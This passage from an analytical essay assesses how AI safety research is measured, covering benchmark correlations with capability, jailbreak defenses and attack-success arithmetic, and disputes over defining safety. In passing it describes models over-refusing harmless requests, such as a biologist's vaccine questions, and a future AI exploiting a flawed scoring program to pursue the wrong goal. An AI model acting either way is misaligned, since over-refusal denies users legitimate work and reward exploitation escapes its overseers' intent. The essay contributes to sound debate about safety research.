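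Bias tests show how this happens. One question in the bias test BBQ says that John and Maria often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

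The results also suggest another explanation for some of the correlations. Benchmarks that scored answers in the same way tended to rank models alike, and a shared scoring method predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusals grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with tests that require a full written reply. A safety benchmark may therefore correlate with capability partly because it uses the same format as capability tests.

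Wang and colleagues' results give another reason to be cautious about single correlations. In the R-Judge test, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognized had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test. This second correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models. A model that calls every record unsafe gets a main score of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of 5 of the 21 models with usable results, even though those 5 could at least partly tell harmless records from unsafe ones.

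The finding that half of the benchmarks track capability doesn't mean that half of safety papers are capability research. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the largest subject in both frontier counts, and found that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve with capability. Their doubts mainly concern alignment training and scalable oversight, which make up 23% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found. Even in those areas, the result shows only that some popular tests can't establish whether a paper made progress on safety.

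### When does a stronger refusal matter?

The case that jailbreak research reduces catastrophic risk is stronger. According to Ren and colleagues, more capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon, but they aren't harder to jailbreak. If this continues, jailbreaks will expose more dangerous knowledge as models improve, and companies can't rely on the next model to fix the problem.

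But the same improvement can be valuable for one purpose and almost useless for another. Suppose an attack works on 10% of attempts and a new defense cuts this to 5%. If the attacks produce insults, there will be half as many insults. Someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon needs only one success, and the chance of that in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − chance per attempt)ⁿ

Over 50 attempts, the defense lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 99.5% to about 92%. The chance per attempt would have to fall below about 1.4% for the attacker to be more likely to fail than succeed, and to about 1 in 10,000 for the chance over 50 attempts to be only 0.5%. A company can also ban people after several attempts, which may help more than improving the model's refusals. Neither measure matters much if the attacker can download an equally knowledgeable model without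 safeguards.

Most safety benchmarks can't distinguish catastrophic harms from minor ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 of them and finds that 79% record only whether a model passes or fails, not how severe the harm would be. On such a benchmark, a model that blocks 95 out of 100 harmful requests gets the same score whether the other five produce crude jokes or recipes for nerve gas.

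A higher refusal rate may also mean only that the model refuses more requests of all kinds. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusing harmless requests annoys users and can block work that lowers risk, for example when a biologist asks about vaccines.

Some evidence suggests that resistance to harmful requests carries over from one setting to another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models that carried out less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks also gave in less often to jailbreaks in ordinary conversation (a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge). The true figure could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. Because both tests mix different kinds of harm, they don't show whether a model that learns to withhold insults also becomes better at withholding weapons advice.

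Ren and colleagues quote the view that a superhuman AI would kill everyone no matter who built it, so keeping it from criminals would achieve little. On this view, jailbreak research is valuable only if it also helps people control such an AI. It might, because an AI system may one day take its goals from another program that scores its actions. If the system can find actions that the program wrongly scores highly, much as an attacker finds prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards, it could pursue the wrong goal very effectively.

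### How wide should "safety" be?

So far, the test has been whether work reduces catastrophic risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to making the reduction of catastrophic risk the center of the field. They fear that this focus excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and could turn people who don't believe in existential risk against safety measures.

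Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 to show what AI safety research contains, and followed references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled data that makes a program less accurate. The smallest was about undesirable behavior by AI agents and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare much of this research to work on the reliability of aircraft and nuclear plants, and conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering.

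The historical account is well supported, since engineers wrote about safety long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The review is weaker evidence about the proportions. It searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of work on robustness. It left out most preprints and all forum posts, where people concerned with existential risk often publish, and it acknowledges both gaps. It also kept only papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. The review therefore shows that many researchers sincerely regard ordinary reliability as safety, but not what share of the field does.

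A critic can accept all of this and still want a separate count of research on existential risk. Nobody would measure research on nuclear war by counting every paper on "security", even if the wider meaning is old and respectable. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to downplay existential risk, so they have little reason to oppose a separate count. They also hope a wider definition will win more support, but that is uncertain. Krueger says that in the United States, the link between safety and work on bias gave opponents an excuse to dismiss the whole subject.

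Silva and Oduro make a more radical objection. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white, prosperous man as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, AI safety does the same when it calls a hypothetical takeover a catastrophe but documented harm to Black people a bias. They cite a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. They also criticize the physicist Max Tegmark for answering an interviewer's question about present dangers, such as biometric surveillance, by saying that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct.

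Tegmark's remark is a poor argument for neglecting other harms. Extinction would be worse than biased surveillance, but what people should work on also depends on how likely each harm is and how much the work would help. Silva and Oduro are also right that general protections can fail particular people, as when a toxicity filter silences speakers of African American English. Racial harm can also be catastrophic, since slavery and colonialism killed people on a catastrophic scale.

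The best reply is that catastrophic risk differs in kind from most of the harms Silva and Oduro describe, whoever suffers them. Extinction is irreversible, while a court or a new law can stop a company from using a biased algorithm, even if it can't undo all the damage. An engineered pandemic would also kill Black people, and might well kill them at higher rates, so a paper on preventing one can protect them without mentioning race. If an AI system's discrimination threatened to cause mass death, it would count as a catastrophic risk under the definition used here, but a count of abstracts can't show whether any system comes close to that. Silva and Oduro also warn against reading their results as a case for absorbing research on race into safety on safety's existing terms.

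Ren and colleagues propose a third boundary, which counts work as safety research only if measurement can distinguish its goals from general improvements in capability. This boundary is useful for deciding what to fund. Companies already have strong reasons to make models more capable, so money for safety does more good if it goes to problems that greater capability won't solve.

However, this boundary is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Scores on tests for unequal treatment in loan decisions correlate weakly with capability, so research on these tests can qualify. The bicycle paper can also qualify, because image-recognition programs don't get better at resisting deliberately altered pictures as they become more accurate. Scalable oversight does badly by this standard, even though its purpose is to supervise AI that surpasses its supervisors. The frontier definition includes scalable oversight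 but leaves out the bicycle paper and usually the loan study, so two definitions that both sound narrow would select quite different papers.

A count based on separability would also change as models improve. ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the best language models of its time, may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but by 2024 its correlation with capabilities was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues accept that safety properties change in this way, which is sensible when deciding what to work on next. But it means that the same experiment could be counted as safety research in 2020 and as ordinary capability research a few years later.
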